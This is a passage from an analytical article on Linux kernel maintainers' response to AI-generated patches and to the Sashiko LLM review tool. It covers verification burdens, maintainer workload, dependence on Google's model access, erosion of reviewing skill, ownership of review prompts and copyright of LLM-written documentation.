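These responses are fairly consistent if kernel developers care much more about who has to verify AI output than about whether an AI produced it. They all move work from the maintainer back to the sender. The rules for bug reports require the reporter to test the bug first, and the rules for patches make the submitter responsible for the code. BPF's maintainers want submitters to have a second LLM check an AI-written patch before sending it.

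This would also explain why the Assisted-by tag lost support while the rule on responsibility stayed. The tag shows that an LLM was involved, but the maintainer still has to read the code. Some maintainers might want to read LLM-assisted patches more closely, but they can't rely on the tag to identify them when so many people leave it out.

The different reception for patches from established developers fits less well. Somebody still has to review a large AI-assisted series from a respected developer, and its size makes that harder. Reputation probably substitutes for evidence that the developer checked the code. A maintainer who has seen someone's careful work for ten years can reasonably assume that this person has read and tested what the LLM wrote, and will still be around to fix it. Torvalds's list of unsolved problems gives reviewers some direct evidence of this. But a careful newcomer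 who did the same checks might get less credit for them.

Sashiko is the hardest case to reconcile with the kernel's response to AI-written bug reports and patches, as Pinchart's July request implied. The May rules require a person who finds a kernel bug with AI to verify it before contacting a maintainer, but Sashiko can send a patch author a finding that no person has verified.

There are some good reasons to treat Sashiko differently from AI-written bug reports and patches sent by strangers. Patch authors know their own code and get only a few findings each from Sashiko. Maintainers can also turn off its emails, but they can't stop strangers from sending large numbers of reports and patches.

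But the kernel's maintainers also write its rules, and they naturally notice the work that falls on them. Sashiko passes much of the checking to patch authors, who have less say. So it may be more accurate to say that maintainers accept AI output when somebody else has to verify it first. That policy is understandable for people with too much to read, but it doesn't treat everyone's time equally.

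Torvalds and Stoakes also see different parts of the process. Torvalds gets most of his patches from maintainers he trusts, after they and other reviewers have removed the bad ones, so he mostly sees AI's successes, such as fixes for real bugs. He notices the problems mainly through larger releases and complaints. Stoakes reads patches near the start and sees the bad ones too. The two could therefore disagree about how well things are going even if they agreed on every fact about AI-written code.

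Some objections aren't about verification. DeVault's concerns about energy use and the political influence of AI companies would remain even if every AI-written patch were perfect. Software Freedom Conservancy considers disclosure a moral duty, so it would presumably want something like the Assisted-by tag even if maintainers found it useless.

### Has Sashiko reduced maintainers' work?

The evidence is indirect and mixed. The clearest sign of extra work is the number of bug fixes that arrive late in a release, when the kernel is supposed to be settling down. In August Torvalds called the large seventh test release of Linux 7.2 "the new normal" and wrote that many of its fixes were "due to review by various AI tools". A week earlier he had called the sixth test release the biggest in years by number of commits, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are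 now the status quo*.

He didn't name Sashiko, and "review" could also mean people running other tools on old code. Still, it's plausible that Sashiko found some of the bugs being fixed. Slashdot's *AI Reviews Bring 'New Normal' to Linux Release Candidates* lists several fixes for "critical and high severity" bugs in hardware monitoring. Guenter Roeck, who maintains that subsystem, had said in May that he trusted Sashiko more than human reviews. Sashiko also uses those severity labels, though they are common in other tools.

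Reviewing a fix takes a maintainer's time now but may save time later. The same release fixed an eight-year-old memory management race that could lead to a use-after-free. Somebody had to review that fix in a busy week, but if nobody had found the bug, a user might have hit it, and a developer could have spent days working out why the machine crashed.

Sashiko can reduce this work by catching bugs in new patches. The patch's author can then fix a bug before it gets into the kernel, so nobody has to report it or write a separate fix. When people run AI tools on existing code, each bug they find leads to a report and a patch. If Sashiko keeps catching about half of the bugs that human reviewers miss, maintainers should eventually have fewer fixes to handle. They would see little of this benefit in the first year, while people are still using AI tools to find bugs in decades of old code.

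BPF's experience is somewhat encouraging, because its developers were among the first to get AI reviews and its fixes now seem to outpace new reports, though Torvalds added "if true" when he repeated Starovoitov's claim about this. But the developers began with a different AI reviewer, before Sashiko's launch, and BPF's maintainers also asked people to check whether a reported problem needs fixing at all. Either that reviewer or the maintainers' request could have helped.

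The evidence from networking suggests the opposite. Networking maintainers had AI reviews of every submission before Sashiko arrived, and by August they were running several models on each patch, but Kicinski still called them "completely overwhelmed". Good AI review wasn't enough to keep up with the number of patches, although the maintainers might have been in even more trouble without it.

Linux 7.3 contained 28% more changes than 6.16, so the average review time per change would have to fall by roughly 22% to keep total review time the same. The necessary reduction is probably larger, because these figures count only accepted changes, and maintainers also spend time on patches they reject. Ts'o has said that Sashiko reduces his workload, but he gave no figure.

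Researchers could measure the effect of Sashiko's emails because subsystems opted in at different times. For KVM, they could compare the number of versions per series, the number of maintainer replies and the time to acceptance before and after the emails began. The same figures for a subsystem without the emails would show how much had changed for other reasons. The comparison would be imperfect because patch authors in every subsystem can read Sashiko's public website, but it would be better than counting how many maintainers say they are overwhelmed.

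## What could the kernel lose by relying on Sashiko?

The kernel could lose free access to a model, some of its developers' reviewing skill, and control over the knowledge in the prompts. Free access would be the easiest to replace, because Sashiko works with other models and large companies could pay for them. Lost skill would take years to rebuild, and people might not notice the loss while the service was still running.

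### What if Google stops paying?

Corbet compared Google's gift of LLM time to the Nexus One, a phone Google once gave to developers, who now have to buy their own. He expected the free LLM time to end too, because he thought AI companies were trying to make people dependent on their models while money was plentiful.

Google shows no sign of withdrawing yet. On 18 November 2026 its cloud blog published an article about the tool by Gushchin and Brewer, who is a Google vice president. The networking developers also have Meta's help. According to Posch, they use their LLM budget for writing and editing commit messages as well as for reviews, so they would lose help with both if the budget ended.

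Reviewing a year's accepted changes would cost an outside customer about $1.3 to $2.7 million at Sashiko's average token use, assuming every patch went through 2.24 versions, the average in networking. Reviewing patches that maintainers never accept would add to that. Several large companies could share the cost without much trouble, but they might pay only for the subsystems they care about and leave the others without reviews.

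Kernel developers have relied on a company's free service before. Ts'o pointed out in May that Intel's zero-day bot, which tests kernel changes, was closed source and ran on very expensive hardware in Intel's data centres. Its reports were useful and had few false positives, so developers decided to be grateful and not worry too much, although Ts'o remembered "some grumbling in the bar" at a conference. He thought they should treat Sashiko the same way.

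Pinchart replied that evening, describing the Intel bot as a closed-source front end. Developers could still compile the kernel and run tests with free tools if Intel stopped paying for the bot, though more slowly, but they could not run Gemini without Google's permission if Google stopped paying for Sashiko. Google could also retire the Gemini version that works best with Sashiko's prompts, and kernel developers would be unable to keep it.

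### Could an open-weight model replace Gemini?

Sashiko can already use open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so their makers can't take them away later.

Corbet's warning led asb to try Sashiko with Kimi K2.5. The early results were promising, but asb described the setup as somewhat improvised and wanted to test it more thoroughly. A review also used more tokens than asb expected, and asb regretted that Corbet's article hadn't estimated how much computing each one needs.

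Open-weight models have improved a lot since then. *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works* reports that Kimi K3, the successor from the Chinese company Moonshot, outperformed other open-weight models. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, it comes close to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and beats every other model, including Claude Opus 4.8. The networking developers' copy of Sashiko was using the older Opus 4.7 in June. K3 can also take in a million tokens at once, slightly more than the 950,000 that Sashiko's sample settings allow for Gemini.

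K3 could therefore probably run Sashiko about as well as the models that kernel developers used in the first half of 2026. Nobody seems to have published a Sashiko score for it, though, and a replacement with the same general ranking might miss different bugs. Gemini, for example, caught misuse of the kernel's DMA functions that three other companies' models missed.

An open-weight model would let kernel developers change suppliers at any time, but they would still need someone to provide the computers. Neurohive puts K3 in the three-trillion-parameter class. Even if each parameter took up only half a byte, the model would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory, dozens of times what a desktop graphics card has. asb ran the much older K2.5 through a paid subscription, not at home.

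### Would people forget how to review?

Corbet hoped that kernel developers would still be able to review patches themselves once the free LLM time ends. If they were losing that ability, it could be hard to notice. Suppose developers post patches with 100 bugs, and Sashiko always finds 53% of the bugs that people miss.

| Situation | Found by people | Found by Sashiko | Reach the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
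| Before Sashiko | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Sashiko added, people review as before | 70 | 16 | 14 |
| People find half as many bugs | 35 | 34 | 31 |
| Sashiko then stops | 35 | 0 | 65 |

In the third row, about as many bugs reach the kernel as before Sashiko, so the figures would not show that people had become much worse at reviewing. When the service stops, the number of bugs reaching the kernel more than doubles.

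Ts'o likes Sashiko partly because it reduces his workload, but he doesn't consider it a substitute for human review. He said it finds problems that people might not notice, but agreed that if reviewers stopped doing their part, "we would be in a world of hurt". Sashiko can save maintainers time without replacing human review if they spend that time on questions it handles badly, such as whether the kernel needs a feature at all. But an overloaded maintainer may use the time to get through more patches instead.

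Human review was already far from perfect before Sashiko. A developer who replied to Kozlowski in May had seen Sashiko find many real bugs in patches that already had "Reviewed-by:" lines, presumably from people. More than half of the memory management patches in the 2024 sample that Lin and colleagues studied had no review on the mailing list. Sashiko can't have replaced much human work where nobody was reading the patches closely.

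### How would beginners learn?

Sashiko may do more harm to people who are still learning to review. A newcomer can start by looking for simple mistakes in other people's patches. In the patch that rejects oversized receive rings, for example, they could notice that the new `return` leaves the driver locked and post a short reply. The author would thank them, and the maintainer might remember their name.

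If Sashiko reports the missing unlock within hours, the beginner has nothing to add. The remaining work for people is mostly about design, which takes years of experience to judge. The kernel could end up with good senior reviewers and nobody ready to replace them, although this would take years to show.

Beginners can still learn from Sashiko's reviews, especially by working out which findings are wrong. Its explanations are long enough to follow and are on the website for almost any patch. But reading an explanation gives less practice than finding the bug yourself. To get that practice, a beginner could review a patch first and then read Sashiko's comments to see what they missed. Sashiko also misses many bugs, so a careful beginner would sometimes find one that it hadn't.

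### Has human review declined?

Nobody seems to have published data showing whether people are reviewing less because of Sashiko. The closest is Kicinski's figure for networking, where the share of changes reviewed by someone from another company fell to a record low of 42.9% in the 7.1 cycle. But Sashiko launched only partway through that cycle, and networking already had an AI reviewer. The share would also fall if the number of patches grew while people did the same amount of reviewing.

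A more useful count would separate experienced reviewers from new ones. If the total number of human reviews stayed the same while fewer people gave their first "Reviewed-by:" line each year, the problem would be among beginners. Such counts work only if the lines come from people, which is another reason it was good that Gushchin paused Sashiko's own "Reviewed-by:" lines after Kozlowski complained.

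The best-documented loss of a reviewer has a different cause. Stoakes cut back in November and blamed the number of AI-generated patch series. In the email that TechPowerUp reproduced, he split his changes by maintainer so that each could take the relevant ones. Those maintainers now have one fewer expert to call on. AI reduced human review here by giving a reviewer too much to read, and better AI reviews might have helped to keep him.

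### Who should look after the prompts?

The subsystem prompts contain knowledge that kernel developers need whether or not they use AI. In a mailing list discussion in December 2025, a developer who had used Mason's prompts with Gemini noted that they record some invariants (rules that the code must always obey) that are missing from the kernel's documentation.

The developer suggested moving the prompts into the kernel source so that they would change along with the code. Suppose the networking core starts holding a lock when it calls a driver's resize function. A prompt that mentions this would be wrong for older kernels that still receive fixes. If the prompts were part of the source, each kernel version would have its own correct copy. A separate collection would have to list the versions to which each rule applies, and someone replied that this would be like sprinkling `#ifdef` blocks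 through the text.

Christopherson supported a similar idea in April. He had complained that he might have to review changes in an outside repository, and a developer named Venkatesh suggested putting details of subsystem behavior in the kernel's documentation, where people could use them too. Christopherson called this a "no brainer".

At the time, the prompts were split between Mason's collection and Sashiko's. Gushchin had told Stoakes in March that maintainers could send their guidance to either one, and that he and Mason would work out how to keep the two in sync. Anyone can copy both, so the greater risk is that several versions diverge and nobody corrects them, rather than that a company takes the knowledge away.

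Moving the prompts into the kernel would slow down corrections. Mason can fix a bad rule the same day, while a kernel patch has to wait for a maintainer who may already have too much to read. Gushchin's separation of facts from instructions would help, because facts about locks could go into the documentation while each tool's developers kept their own instructions and changed them whenever they liked.

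Someone also has to know whether the facts in the prompts are right. Mason wanted each subsystem to own its prompts, and for those that weren't interested would either limit the prompts to obviously correct details or not run reviews at all. The scheduler and NFS maintainers had contributed their own files, and others had reviewed the BPF and block-storage material. Many of the remaining guides were largely written by AI. In April Mason cheerfully admitted to linking one of the six memory management guides in the hope that Stoakes would be unable to resist correcting them all.

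A proposal for the 2026 Linux Plumbers Conference would make this less dependent on luck. According to the proposal, the prompts were still outside the kernel source, nobody was named as responsible for them, and there was no check on whether they were right. Each subsystem would name an owner for its review guidance in the MAINTAINERS file, separate from the code's maintainer. The owner would cite a specification or the source for each claim, and link each rule to a real patch whose correct verdict is known.

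For the ring driver, a rule might require every exit from the resize function to release the lock. The owner could link the rule to version 1 of the patch, which breaks it, and version 2, which follows it. After any change to the guide or the model, Sashiko should still report version 1 and accept version 2. Because Sashiko's results vary between runs, only repeated runs could show whether a change had made the guide worse.

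A separate owner would spare the maintainer some work, and the job might suit a developer learning the subsystem. That developer would still need an expert to confirm the difficult rules. It is unclear whether kernel developers have adopted the proposal.

### Who owns documentation that an LLM wrote?

Moving AI-written guides into the kernel would also raise a copyright question. In the April discussion of Gushchin's announcement, Ts'o said developers could safely ignore copyright when an LLM reviews code, but not when they paste LLM-written text into the documentation. The text of a review normally stays in an email, but people copy and distribute the documentation with Linux.

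Ts'o described two copyright problems. The text might have no copyright, which he understood to be the European Commission's position on purely machine-written work. That seems fairly harmless, because a person's later changes could still be protected and the kernel could distribute the result under its usual licence. The more serious possibility is that an LLM reproduces somebody else's text. Ts'o mentioned researchers who had extracted 96% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and worried that a paragraph from a book about Linux could get into the documentation in the same way.

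The risk for a typical guide is probably small. The researchers were trying to extract a book, while a model that summarises a subsystem's locking has the source code in front of it. If it copies a comment from that code, the kernel already has the right to use it. But a general explanation of how Linux manages memory is more likely to resemble a textbook.

Ts'o suggested using an LLM only to list what the documentation lacks, and having a person write the missing text from scratch. He added that he wasn't a lawyer. Stoakes at first thought nobody was proposing AI-written documentation, and said he had already rejected some poor examples of it for memory management. When Mason told him that LLMs had written most of the subsystem guides, he conceded that Ts'o had a point.

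It is unclear whether kernel developers have decided anything about the guides in particular. The kernel has general rules in two documents, one on AI coding assistants and one on tool-generated content. Stoakes (2026), in *[PATCH] docs*, proposed in July that the two documents link to each other. Anyone who submitted a guide as a kernel patch would have to certify their right to contribute it, as with code. Certification makes that person responsible for the text, but it doesn't help them find out whether a model copied a paragraph from a book they haven't read.
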